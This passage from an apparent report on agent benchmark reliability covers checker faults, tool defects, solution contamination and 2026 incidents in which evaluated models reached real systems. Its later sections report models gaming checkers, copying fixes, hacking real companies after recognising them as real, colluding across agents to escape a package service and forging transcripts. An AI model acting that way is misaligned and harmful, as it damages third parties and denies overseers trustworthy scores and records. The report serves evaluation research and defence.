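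| BenchGuard on BIXBench | Expert revisions | 31 | 38.7% | 67.7% |

If 73% of the major findings are valid, the share of tasks with a major fault would fall from 25.7% to about 19%. This correction is rough because one task can have several findings and the reviewed sample came from 12 prominent benchmarks out of the 168.

The BIXBench figures measure how well a tool's findings match the experts' revisions, which is not the same as precision. A reported fault that the experts did not revise may be the tool's mistake or something the experts missed. Tu and colleagues make this point about their own results and call the measure "finding alignment". The human reviews are better evidence of precision because someone judged each finding directly, but the samples are small.

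Across eight benchmarks, the share of tasks the tool flagged for major faults was an average of 8.5 percentage points higher when it could read run records. But the versions with and without run records often disagreed. On average, the version with only the task files gave a major rating to just 53% of the tasks that the other version rated major.

### When the auditor makes the same mistakes as the evaluated model

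In these audits, the auditor may share the errors of the models that the benchmark evaluates. Suppose one family of models usually gets a chemistry question wrong, and the stored answer is correct. An auditor from the same family may report the stored answer as a mistake. If the benchmark's maintainers then delete the question, the whole family's scores go up.

Higher scores after an audit are weak evidence that it worked, because a filter that tends to remove tasks that models fail would also raise scores. Removing the tasks flagged by Auto Benchmark Audit raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Wang and colleagues report a separate test meant to rule out that agents' failures caused the extra findings from run records.

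Adding another language model as a reviewer offers only partial protection, since both models may share a misconception. The score patterns in *Fantastic Bugs* don't depend on a model judging the question, but shared errors can distort them too. If the strongest models all make the same mistake on a sound question and weaker models don't, the question's stored answer will look wrong.

Running a solution through a checker, as *Veritas* does, gives better evidence than an auditing model's prediction of what the checker would do, but it can't establish whether the solution deserved to pass. On Terminal-Bench, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 solutions that the researchers had tried to damage. On inspection, 34 of these still met every requirement, often because the damage had removed only a printed message or a redundant check. The other 10 were false passes, so counting all 44 as checker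 faults would have overstated the problem more than fourfold.

Someone who understands the task has to make that last decision. OpenAI's engineers, for example, judged each flagged SWE-bench Pro task from the instruction, tests and reference solution before reading the automated analysis. Reviewing flagged tasks can catch an auditor's false alarms, but not the faults the auditor missed.

To measure how many faults an audit misses, researchers need an independently compiled list of faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had repaired 21 separate faults without seeing Wang and colleagues' results. Auto Benchmark Audit fully identified 14 of them and partly identified another 3. It also found 10 of the 12 confirmed faults in ScienceAgentBench, but this is weaker evidence because BenchGuard had produced that list. A fault that language models tend to overlook would probably be missing from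 both the list and Auto Benchmark Audit's results.

Where no independent list exists, people can review a random sample of the tasks that the auditor did not flag. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, they could have read perhaps 50 of the 445 unflagged tasks. If 5 had been broken, the best estimate would have been that the audit missed about 45 broken tasks, with a wide margin of error.

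## Checkers that read a changed environment

A checker can apply the right rule and return the right verdict but still lead to a wrong score if it changes the environment and another part of the pipeline reads that environment later. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) found such a fault in the original τ-bench. The fault had inflated the success rate in Chen's own experiments from 65.5% to 94.3%.

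### How a correct checker led to wrong scores

τ-bench stores a reference solution for each task, which is a list of tool calls that solve it. To find out what the database should look like at the end, the checker runs those calls in the same database that the agent has just used:

1. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the database's contents, for the state the agent left.
2. It resets the database to the task's starting state.
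3. It runs the reference solution and computes a hash of the result.
4. It compares the two hashes and returns a verdict.

After resetting the database, the checker never restores the agent's version. Its verdict is still right because it hashed that version before the reset. τ-bench's own runner uses that verdict and doesn't read the database again, so the fault doesn't affect its scores.

Chen's harness scored each run separately after the session had ended, and by then the benchmark had already run its checker. Suppose that in the airline task the agent says goodbye without moving the booking to Friday:

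| Step | Database afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent says goodbye | Original flight, no fee | |
| The checker hashes the database, resets it and runs the reference solution | Friday flight, $50 fee | Fail, which is correct |
| The harness scores the run again | Friday flight, $50 fee | Pass, which is wrong |

The second reading compares the reference solution with itself, so it would pass no matter what the agent did. Chen confirmed this with a test run in which the agent changed nothing and only said goodbye.

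τ-bench's code had the unsafe side effect, and Chen's code did the second reading. Nothing specified which part of the pipeline could read the database, or when, so neither piece of code looked wrong on its own. Other people's τ-bench scores would have the same error only if their harnesses also score a run again after the session ends, and Chen doesn't estimate how many do.

### Correcting the scores by replay

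The faulty scores came from a study of whether the simulated customer's language affects the results. The study ran every combination of 30 retail tasks, four agents, six models playing the customer and two languages three times, for a total of 4,320 runs. Chen couldn't regenerate these runs because the model provider offered no effective random seed and no fixed model versions. But the harness had recorded every tool call, so Chen replayed them on a clean database and compared each end state with the reference.

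The number of runs that passed the database comparison fell from 4,194 to 2,883. Overall success, which also requires certain text in the agent's replies, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. No run changed from failure to success, as expected from a fault that replaces the agent's work with the right answer.

Two checks suggest that the replay was faithful. In 137 runs the agent reached the step limit, so the session never ended normally and the faulty code never ran. The original labels for those runs were therefore correct, and the replay reproduced all of them. It also reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool results, character for character.

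The second check would miss a difference in the database that no tool result showed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a similar limitation in restoring saved states. Each state was restored five times, and all 144 hash comparisons passed. The hashes also exposed all 45 deliberately planted single-field changes. But a hash covers only what is in the snapshot, so matching hashes can't reveal that the snapshot left something out.

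Apart from the 137 runs that reached the step limit, the other 4,183 runs ended normally, and the fault should have given each of them a database pass. The remaining 11 of the 4,194 recorded passes would then belong to runs that reached the step limit. If so, the recorded differences between agents came almost entirely from whether they finished the conversation and used the required words, and the original labels measured little else.

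The correction lowered some agents' scores more than others:

| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | −33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | −24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | −33.1 |

The fault hid a real gap but did not produce a clear false winner, because DeepSeek's recorded lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was only 0.28 points, well within the margin of error. After the correction, Qwen3.7-Plus leads DeepSeek by 8.8 points (interval 2.0 to 15.6) and Qwen3.8-Max leads it by 7.6 points (0.5 to 14.7). The two Qwen models are too close to separate.

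The effect also varied by task. The median task lost 19.1 points and nine of the 30 lost more than 40. Someone with scores from a similar harness therefore couldn't correct them by subtracting 29 points and would have to replay the runs.

### Eight tests for a checker

Chen turned the lesson into a set of eight tests for checkers. To use them, a tester must be able to create a fresh environment, take a signature (such as a hash) of the state that the checker grades, and call the checker. Five of the tests check invariants, which are properties that should hold for any task. The other three are known-answer controls, which use runs whose correct verdict the tester already knows.

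| Test | Type | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call | Invariant | Calling the checker leaves the graded state unchanged |
| Repeat scoring | Invariant | Two calls on the same run give the same verdict and leave the same state |
| Scoring order | Invariant | The verdict doesn't depend on which runs the checker scored earlier |
| Crash | Invariant | If the checker fails part-way, it restores the state and reports the error |
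| End of session | Invariant | After the session ends, the environment still holds what the agent left, with no extra actions recorded |
| Empty run | Control | A run that does nothing fails, and so does one that says the required words without making the required changes |
| Reference solution | Control | The reference solution passes |
| Alternative wording | Control | An accepted alternative spelling of a required output passes |

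Invariants and controls are both necessary. The invariants would not expose a checker that passes every run if it leaves the database untouched, and the controls can miss a checker that changes the database but still returns the right verdict each time.

To measure how well the tests work, Chen deliberately added faults to a repaired version of the checker. There were seven classes of fault and 21 variants in all. Chen ran each variant on the retail domain, the airline domain and a small artificial domain, which makes 63 combinations. In six of these, Chen's probes found no difference in behaviour between the altered checker and the repaired one. The main result uses the other 57:

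| Injected fault | Combinations | Detected | Test that detection depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the state and never restores it | 9 | 9 | Empty run |
| Restores the state only if scoring succeeds | 9 | 9 | Crash |
| Restores the database but not the list of actions | 9 | 9 | No single test |
| Verdict depends on scoring order | 9 | 9 | Scoring order |
| Always passes | 9 | 6 | Empty run |
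| Ignores the database | 7 | 7 | Empty run |
| Accepts only the exact required text | 5 | 5 | Alternative wording |

The tests detected 54 of the 57 and did not flag the repaired checker. They also flagged two of the six unresolved combinations, which brings the total to 56 of 63 if those six are included.

The three misses are the same variant in each of the three domains, a checker that catches its own exception (the signal a program sends when something goes wrong). When this checker hits an error while running the reference solution, it returns a verdict as if nothing had happened. The crash test triggers an error inside the checker, but no exception comes out, so the test finds no crash to examine and records "not applicable".

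The fault therefore removes the condition that the test needs to run. A stricter test could treat a normal verdict as a failure here, because the tester knows that an error occurred. More generally, anyone reading the results of such a suite should investigate each "not applicable" instead of counting it as a pass.

Chen recommends adding the repeat-scoring and end-of-session tests to the automatic tests of any harness that grades agents. Both run without a reference solution, a model call or a person, and either would have caught the τ-bench fault.

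*EnvOS* (2026) offers some further evidence for combining different kinds of test. It planted 15 corruptions in the records of computer-use agents. The researchers' existing pipeline missed 7, including truncated records and outdated pages. A repaired log checker missed 6, including changes in the wrong order. A full reconstruction of events, with both kinds of check, missed none. The researchers built these cases themselves and ran them only once.

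### An agent that does nothing must not pass

The empty-run test is simple enough to add to most harnesses. A minimal version, combined with the end-of-session test, looks like this:

```
for task in tasks:
    if not reference_solution_changes_database(task):
        continue                          # doing nothing may be correct

    env = fresh_environment(task)
    start = signature(env)

    end_session(env, last_message="Goodbye")   # no tool calls

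    assert signature(env) == start        # ending the session changed nothing
    assert harness_score(env) == FAIL     # doing nothing doesn't pass
    assert harness_score(env) == FAIL     # nor does it on a second reading
    assert signature(env) == start        # scoring changed nothing
```

The harness has to take the signature before the session ends. In τ-bench, the checker runs as part of ending the session, so a signature taken afterwards would already describe the reference solution. The test must also call the function that the harness uses for its scores. If Chen had tested only the verdict that τ-bench's checker returned at the end of the session, the test would have passed, because that verdict was correct.

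The test skips tasks where the right response is to leave the database unchanged, since an agent that does nothing can pass them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that, for this reason, an agent that returns immediately scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6.0% on its retail tasks.

Running a checker on the reference solution shows whether it fails everything. *Anchor* (2026) reports both this test and the empty-run test for ERP-Bench, a benchmark of tasks in business software. The reference solution got full marks on all 300 tasks, and the empty run got zero on all 300. However, a checker that rejects an empty run may still accept other bad runs. *Veritas* caught 33 τ²-bench checkers accepting incomplete or altered runs, and all 33 reject a run that does nothing.

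A harness can also be designed to avoid the τ-bench fault. The checker could run the reference solution in a separate copy of the database, or the harness could save the first verdict and never score the run again. An auditor who wants an independent reading of the end state should take it before the checker runs. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) does this with separate queries.

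### Limits of the audit

Chen wrote both the tests and the faulty checkers, including one class that copies the fault already found, so the result of 54 out of 57 is not a detection rate for unknown faults. Faults in future benchmarks may look quite different.

The tests have also, in effect, worked on only one real benchmark. Of the three test domains, retail and airline have different tasks, tools and databases but share scoring code, and Chen wrote the third, which is artificial.

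Chen tried but failed to apply the tests to a second benchmark, AppWorld, where agents work with simulated everyday apps. The reference-solution test needs a correct end state for comparison. AppWorld builds that state only inside its own run loop, and Chen's harness couldn't reconstruct it from the recorded calls. Three of the 21 held-out tasks looked usable but were false positives caused by the same reconstruction problem. Chen therefore reports no detection rate for AppWorld.

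Some kinds of replay are possible in AppWorld. The audit of side-effect loopholes replayed AppWorld runs from a reset database and compared the number of changes in each table with the number in a correct run, which requires much less than the complete reference state. The obstacle is probably specific to tests like Chen's, which use the benchmark's code from outside and require the exact correct result.

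The corrected τ-bench scores cover only 30 tasks and four agents from one provider. The replay corrected the database comparison and left the verdicts on required text unchanged. It also can't show whether the reference solutions are right or whether stored records support a published score. Other researchers have studied the latter question by putting bounds on the score.

### Scoring too early

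Chen's harness read the database too late, but a harness can also read it too early. Suppose the airline's booking system applies a change one second after accepting it. If the agent stops as soon as the system accepts the change, a checker that reads the database immediately will find the old flight.

In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) built a small service to show that a checker can score a run before its writes finish. They replayed fixed tool calls without a model and delayed each write by 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Scoring as soon as the run stopped gave the wrong final result in all 150 trials with a delay, while waiting for the write to finish gave the right result in all of them.

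A late write can also change the next run. When two runs shared the service's state, the first run's write altered the second run's score in 150 of 200 pairs, which were again all the pairs with a delay. This never happened when each run had its own storage, or when the harness waited for the first run's write to finish, then reset the service and checked the result. The wait has to come before the reset because a pending write can undo it.

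Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays and the sharing, so these counts don't measure how often real benchmarks have the problem. They recommend giving a final verdict only once every operation that could change it has finished, failed or been confirmed as cancelled. Otherwise, the harness should record the result as unresolved. Connected runs also shouldn't count as separate attempts, because measures such as pass^k assume that one attempt doesn't affect the next.

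### Tools that differ from their documentation

Even a checker that reads the right state at the right time depends on the benchmark's tools having changed that state correctly. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* by writing a contract for each tool, which turns the tool's documentation into rules that a program can check: when the tool should refuse, what it should change and which arguments should affect the result. The program creates a fresh environment, saves its state before and after calling the tool, and compares the change with the contract.

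One tool in τ²-bench's telecom domain adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. Its documentation says the line must be active, but someone had commented out the code that checks this. When the program requested 40 GB for a suspended line, the tool added the data and billed the customer $80.

To see whether this could affect scores, the researchers took the 1,120 telecom tasks whose reference solution uses the tool. They edited each solution to suspend the line before adding data and resume it afterwards. The benchmark's checker passed all 1,120 edited runs. After the researchers repaired the tool so that it refused the request, the checker failed all of them. So the checker can pass a run that includes an action the documentation forbids. None of the original reference solutions adds data to an inactive line, though, and the researchers had no ag runs from which to measure how often agents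 do this.

Comparing databases can miss a faulty tool. In the airline domain, the tool that cancels a reservation doesn't release the seats. The reference solution and the agent both use this tool, so both databases contain the same error and match. Replaying recorded calls, as Chen did, wouldn't reveal the error either.

MedAgentBench tests agents on simulated health records. When an agent sends a change to a patient's record, the harness returns a message saying the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but no code changes the record. The MedAgentBench paper describes this as a deliberate simplification, though the agent sees no mention of it. The checker then uses the success message as evidence that the agent made the change.

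The benchmark has 150 tasks that call for a change. The checker marks 60 of them from the transcript alone and the other 90 from the transcript and stored records, but it never reads the change back. The published success rates on these tasks, which run from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models, therefore measure whether the agent sent the right request, which may still be useful. But an agent that looks up the record afterwards would find its change missing and might waste steps trying again.

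Bellibatlu and colleagues audited 34 tools in four benchmarks and confirmed seven tool defects, plus MedAgentBench's reliance on the success message. They chose some of the tools because they already knew of a problem, so these counts don't show how common defects are. They later checked all 25 tools that change data in AgentDojo, a security benchmark, and at least five didn't behave as documented. One of them cancels a calendar event, which should remove it from the calendar, but the tools that list events still show it.

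The true number could be well above 5, because the program misses most faults. When the researchers planted faults in real tools, it caught 11 of the 44 that they could score. In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract had a relevant rule, but none of the program's calls made the fault visible. The program also wrongly flagged 2 of 5 harmless cases designed to look suspicious. People first found seven of the eight confirmed problems by reading the code, and mostly used the program to confirm them.

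The researchers don't count a simplification as a defect if the agent can read about it, so a maintainer can fix some of these problems by correcting the documentation. For MedAgentBench, they also recommend that the checker read the stored record instead of the success message. This would require the harness to actually make the change.

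## Tests that give the evaluated system too much access

MedAgentBench's agents could do less than the harness told them. The opposite mismatch is also common: the evaluated system can see or reach something that the test's designers assumed it couldn't. This can cause three different problems, shown here with the airline task:

| Problem | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Solution contamination | The system can reach the answer during the run | The agent finds a file with the expected database and copies the changes from it |
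| Checker gaming | The run satisfies the check without doing the task | The checker looks for the words "booking confirmed", and the agent writes them without moving the booking |
| Containment failure | The run affects systems outside the test | The agent changes a booking at a real airline |

Solution contamination occurs when an agent finds a benchmark's answers during a run. This can happen even with a new benchmark if the answers are online, although a new benchmark does avoid training-data contamination, where the model has seen the answers before the run starts.

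### A US government review of agent logs

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, searched its old logs for solution contamination and checker gaming, both of which it calls "cheating". Hamin and Edelman define cheating in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that undermines the measurement. A model can cheat without breaking a stated rule. CAISI explains in the *Background* to its review that a score's validity depends on what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the model understood.

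There were too many logs for people to read, so CAISI built a tool, described in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). It worked in these steps:

1. Three language models received each transcript with the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. The list had examples of what to flag and what to leave alone.
2. Each model reported any cheating it found, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages.
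3. The tool averaged the confidence scores, and CAISI reported cases with an average of at least 5.
4. People checked every case where cheating appeared to have produced a pass.

Without the intended solution, the reviewing models often flagged legitimate solutions to hacking challenges, where designers hide the answer in many different ways. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the models became much more reliable once they had the intended solution, but gives no figures.

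The confirmed cases were these:

| Benchmark | What the models did | Problem | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking challenges | Found answers or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check or wrote code that only suited the tests | Checker gaming | 0.2% |
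| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Caused the required effect without using the intended vulnerability | Checker gaming | 4.8% |

These shares are lower bounds because the tool may have missed cases. They are also averages over models, which can hide a larger effect on a single model. On SWE-bench Verified, five models attempted 498 tasks once each. The five cases of checker gaming make up only 0.2% of the logs, but all of them came from OpenAI's o4-mini and added one percentage point to its score, which could change its place in a close ranking.

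The high rate on CVE-Bench came largely from a few of the 15 tasks. Each task requires an agent to use a known software vulnerability to cause a specific effect on a server, but the checker only tests for the effect. Several models caused it in other ways on the same few tasks. The loopholes were probably easy to find, since even GPT-4o, one of the older models, used one.

Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. CAISI found that every model it checked on Cybench guessed an answer at least once, and some did so in most of their attempts at the tasks, but no guess was right. Some models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the harness restores the tests before scoring. These attempts didn't change any scores, but they would matter to an evaluator who wants to know how a model behaves.

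### Coding tasks that came with the fix

A SWE-bench environment should contain only the project as it was before the fix. But the official environments also included later version history, with the fix itself, so an agent could read the answer without going online. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) confirms the fault and says its team switched to corrected environments. It also warns that a model trained in the faulty environments can learn to look for future changes, which would make the problem worse in later evaluations.

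The same kind of leak later appeared in SWE-Bench Pro. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), all four agent benchmarks used to test the Laguna models were exposed to some degree, through version histories or solutions on the web. The Laguna team removed the histories before its runs, then checked the runs for cheating with a judge and by hand, and found no significant cases.

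Models differ greatly in how much they use such access. CAISI found that Claude Opus 4 had looked at some later code changes on SWE-bench Verified, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 351 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, one frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub and passed.

Only 237 of those 351 passes remained when the researchers blocked GitHub. The model could apparently solve about two-thirds of these tasks without copying, so discarding all 351 passes would have underestimated its ability, while keeping them all would have overestimated it by up to 114 tasks.

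Some of those 114 may have failed by chance on the second attempt. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of the benchmark that blocked leaks. After that repair, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Chance alone would produce about as many changes each way, so the leaks probably explain most of the 186.

### When exposure changes a score

An opening in a test doesn't show that a particular score is wrong. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, built an audit method called HackDetect around this point. It examines the stored records of a finished run and asks:

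1. **Exposure:** could the agent reach information or controls that the task was supposed to withhold?
2. **Use:** did the agent ignore them, come across them, or use them to get its result?
3. **Credit:** did the affected part of the result earn marks?

A filter first picks out parts of the record that might matter, such as a file the agent opened. A language-model judge answers the questions about each part and must cite evidence. HackDetect then checks that the cited events and files exist and that the checker gave credit for the affected work.

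HackDetect counts a score as misleading only if copied work earns credit. Suppose the airline agent opens a folder and sees a file containing the expected database. The result stands if the agent never reads the file, or if it reads the file but the contents don't affect what it does. If it copies the answer and the checker still fails the run, the leak hasn't raised the score.

A score can also mislead when the agent has not tried to exploit the test. In one run on WildClawBench, a benchmark of long tasks, the checker gave full marks to an empty submission. HackDetect records this as a misleading score without exploitation by the agent, since the fault is entirely in the scoring.

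Where a comparable run without the shortcut exists, the researchers also measure how much the score was inflated:

G = score with the shortcut − score without it

On the 351 tasks where the model copied from GitHub, G would be (351 − 237) / 351, or about 0.32. HackDetect's judge can't be used to calculate G because it establishes only that copied work earned credit. Finding out whether the agent would have passed without copying requires another run.

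*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 23 of 100 sampled tasks in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro V2 accept a solution written to satisfy the tests without fixing the problem. The auditors produced those solutions deliberately, so the result shows that these tasks can be exploited. It doesn't show that ordinary agents exploit them, and the 23% is not an estimate of how many of those agents' passes are false.

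Shao and colleagues applied HackDetect to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks and found misleading scores in 431. Of these, 331 came from one benchmark, Frontier Science, where agents often found the paper behind a question and copied its solution. The paper reports this as 67.0% of runs, but the audit covered only the 494 runs that passed. The share of all 960 attempts is about 34%.

The rates for other benchmarks are harder to interpret. For five of them, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the researchers selected runs that already looked suspicious. Internal benchmarks at Tencent, where the first author's team works, had only 3 misleading scores in 981 runs, but outsiders can't easily check that result.

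The judge was fairly accurate on runs that people had labelled. It matched all 21 labels on one benchmark, including cases where an agent read a withheld file but didn't use it. On 53 Frontier Science runs, it found 29 of the 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine ones. The true rate of copying may therefore be higher than reported.

Measured inflation ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 in five cases, on a scale where 1 is full marks. The researchers don't present these cases as typical, and one came from a probe they had constructed. The Frontier Science figure, 0.447, is the difference between the average score of answers that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and the average score of the rest (0.403). Access to the paper may not explain the whole difference, because agents may have found papers more often for some kinds of question.

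### Evaluations that reached real systems

Solution contamination and checker gaming distort scores, but in 2026 evaluations at Anthropic and OpenAI damaged other organisations' systems. Both companies were testing how well their models could hack, and they ran the tests without their public products' safeguards to measure what the models could do.

| Company | What the designers assumed | What was true |
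|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The test machines had no internet access | A misconfiguration had left them connected |
| OpenAI | Agents could use the network only to install software packages | The package service had an unknown vulnerability that gave a way out |
| OpenAI | Agents running at the same time could not communicate | They could leave messages for each other in the package service |
| OpenAI | Every task had a solution | Some tasks were impossible |

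Anthropic disclosed its incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After hearing about OpenAI's incident, it had reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. An outside company, Irregular, ran the test environments, and because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither knew that the environments were connected to the internet.

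The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. When the models reached real systems, they mostly treated those systems as part of the exercise. In four runs, the invented target shared its name with a real company's web domain, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into that company's systems instead. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but this did not cause it to stop.

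In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had considered that it might be on the real internet but wrongly concluded that it wasn't. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to a failure of the harness and its operation than of the models' alignment. The false statement in the prompt supports that view, but it doesn't fully explain the runs where Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real system. This is also the company's own account, published without any of the transcripts. Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

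OpenAI's incident happened earlier in July, during tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's package service was meant to let agents install necessary software without contacting the public internet directly. Agents got past this control and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

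METR investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

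The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In its first account on July 21, OpenAI (2026) emphasized instead that the models wanted to obtain the test's solutions. METR's explanation fits the sequence of events better. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see whether they had obtained the answer legitimately.

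OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. According to METR, the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. The checker was therefore easy to game, but the agents spent days trying to defeat the missing check.

The agents still looked for some solutions, among other things. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists solutions among the less common reasons that agents gave for joining. Greenblatt was one of the investigators, so this adds detail from the same inquiry but is not separate confirmation.

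The agents also tried to alter their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, at least one recorded tool call or result was false. The forgeries METR found were small tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the record, but METR might have missed a more careful one. Transcripts are normally judged on the assumption that the harness wrote them and the evaluated system couldn't change them, and this incident shows that the assumption needs testing too.

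METR's findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts. They couldn't run the internal model responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could remove non-public information, although METR says the removals it didn't flag were unimportant to its conclusions.

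### Closing the network without breaking the task

Cutting off the network prevents an agent from looking up answers online and makes outside systems harder to reach. This may have little downside for a coding task if the environment already contains the software the task needs. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline.

CAISI's evaluations of hacking ability still let agents install packages and visit approved sites. In the old logs, agents had used the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation, and CAISI didn't want to underestimate what they could do under realistic conditions. The OpenAI incident, which happened after CAISI published this advice, shows the risk of such exceptions, because agents escaped through the service they used to install packages.

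As Dong and colleagues point out, searching the web is the ability under test for a research agent, so an offline version would measure something else. The designer can instead check what the agent retrieves for leaks. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes between search results that reveal the benchmark's name or a question's identifier, pages that give away context about the question, and pages that state the answer. A page with the answer is a much stronger reason to doubt a result than a link the agent never opened.

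Another option is to use tasks whose answers aren't online. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, prefers its own benchmark, built from private code, partly because agents can then use their normal tools. When it tests agents on public projects, it removes the version history and blocks all network access except to package registries. A drawback of private tasks is that outsiders can't inspect them for the faults described in earlier sections.

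Agents still have a reason to look for shortcuts after the network is closed. When Dan and colleagues closed it, some agents that could no longer download a fix tampered with other software in the test environment, which could affect the tests. The researchers responded by copying only the agent's proposed code changes into a clean environment and scoring them there, so that nothing else the agent had changed would affect the score.

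Restricting network access may also make some tasks impossible. METR's findings suggest that impossible tasks could encourage cheating, although the tasks in that incident were impossible for a different reason. The designer should therefore run a reference solution under the agent's network restrictions and state those restrictions in the instructions.

Before each run, the harness can also try to reach an outside address from the agent's environment and stop if it succeeds. This check would probably have caught Anthropic's misconfiguration, but it would not have caught OpenAI's problem, because direct internet access was blocked there and the agents had to break through the package service first. Detecting that kind of failure requires testing the permitted services and monitoring the agents while they run.

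## From single verdicts to a published score

After the evaluator responds, the harness turns its verdicts into a score. It parses each verdict, retries or drops failed calls, labels each run with a model and its settings, and averages the results. A fault in any of these steps can change the score even if the evaluator judged every run correctly.

### Parsing errors and failed calls

A parsing fault can make a task impossible to pass. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe moving more than 80 benchmarks to Harbor, a Python library that runs agents in isolated environments. When they ran the benchmarks' reference solutions, some failed only because of how code parsed text. SWT-Bench, a coding benchmark, stores a list of tests that a correct solution should turn from failing to passing. On nine tasks its code can't parse the list and treats it as empty,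 so even the reference solution scores zero. SWE-bench Pro's grader rejects a reference patch that doesn't end with a newline, and an agent's correct patch could presumably fail the same way.

Every way of handling failed calls can bias the score. Suppose an agent would pass 90% of 50 short tasks and 30% of 50 long ones, for an overall score of 60%, but a provider outage interrupts ten of the long runs. Counting the ten as failures gives an expected score of 57%. Dropping them gives 63.3%, because the remaining tasks are easier on average. Rerunning them gives 60%, as long as the agent's own behaviour didn't cause the interruption.

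Reruns can also inflate a score. If the harness gave every failed run a second attempt, an agent that passes 60% of attempts would score 84%. The evaluator therefore needs a rule that depends on the cause of the failure. Shi and colleagues used this one:

| Rerun | Keep the result |
|---|---|
| The model's API rejected the login, hit a rate limit or had an outage | The agent ran out of time |
| The harness couldn't create the environment or download its software | The model refused the task |
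| The judge's API failed and returned a malformed reply | The agent's own strategy used up its output or context limit |
| A result file was corrupted or never saved | The submitted solution made the checker time out |

When the cause was unclear, they inspected the transcript and recorded their decision. *Coati* (2026), which tests phone agents on the AndroidWorld benchmark, uses a narrower rule. Its harness reruns an episode only if the environment failed before the agent acted. This leaves less room for excusing an agent's mistakes, but a crash later in the run presumably still counts against the agent.

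Shi and colleagues first ran 1% of each benchmark's tasks, then 10%, then the rest, to catch faults before paying for a full evaluation. In the first phase they checked that the environment started, the agent received the right instruction, the checker ran, and the harness saved the score, token counts and transcript. After each job they looked for missing records, jobs in which every run had failed, and sudden rises in errors.

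A small sample will catch a scaffold that fails to install, since that affects every run. It is much less likely to catch a fault confined to a few tasks. Four random tasks from SWT-Bench's 433 would have about an 8% chance of including any of the nine with the parsing fault. Running all the reference solutions is a better test for that kind of fault.

### Labels that don't match the run

A harness usually records the settings it requested, which may differ from those the model ran with. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, found this with gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with three levels of reasoning effort. Epoch accessed the model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. One provider, Amazon Bedrock, didn't receive the effort setting correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels. A leaderboard built from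 those runs would have shown three settings when the model had probably used only one. Token counts might have exposed the fault, because higher effort normally produces longer reasoning.

Other providers returned empty replies or cut answers off before the maximum length they advertised. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and scored it as a wrong answer if it still failed, so providers that often hit rate limits lost a lot of points. It used this rule only to compare providers. For its public results, it normally clears all errors before reporting a score.

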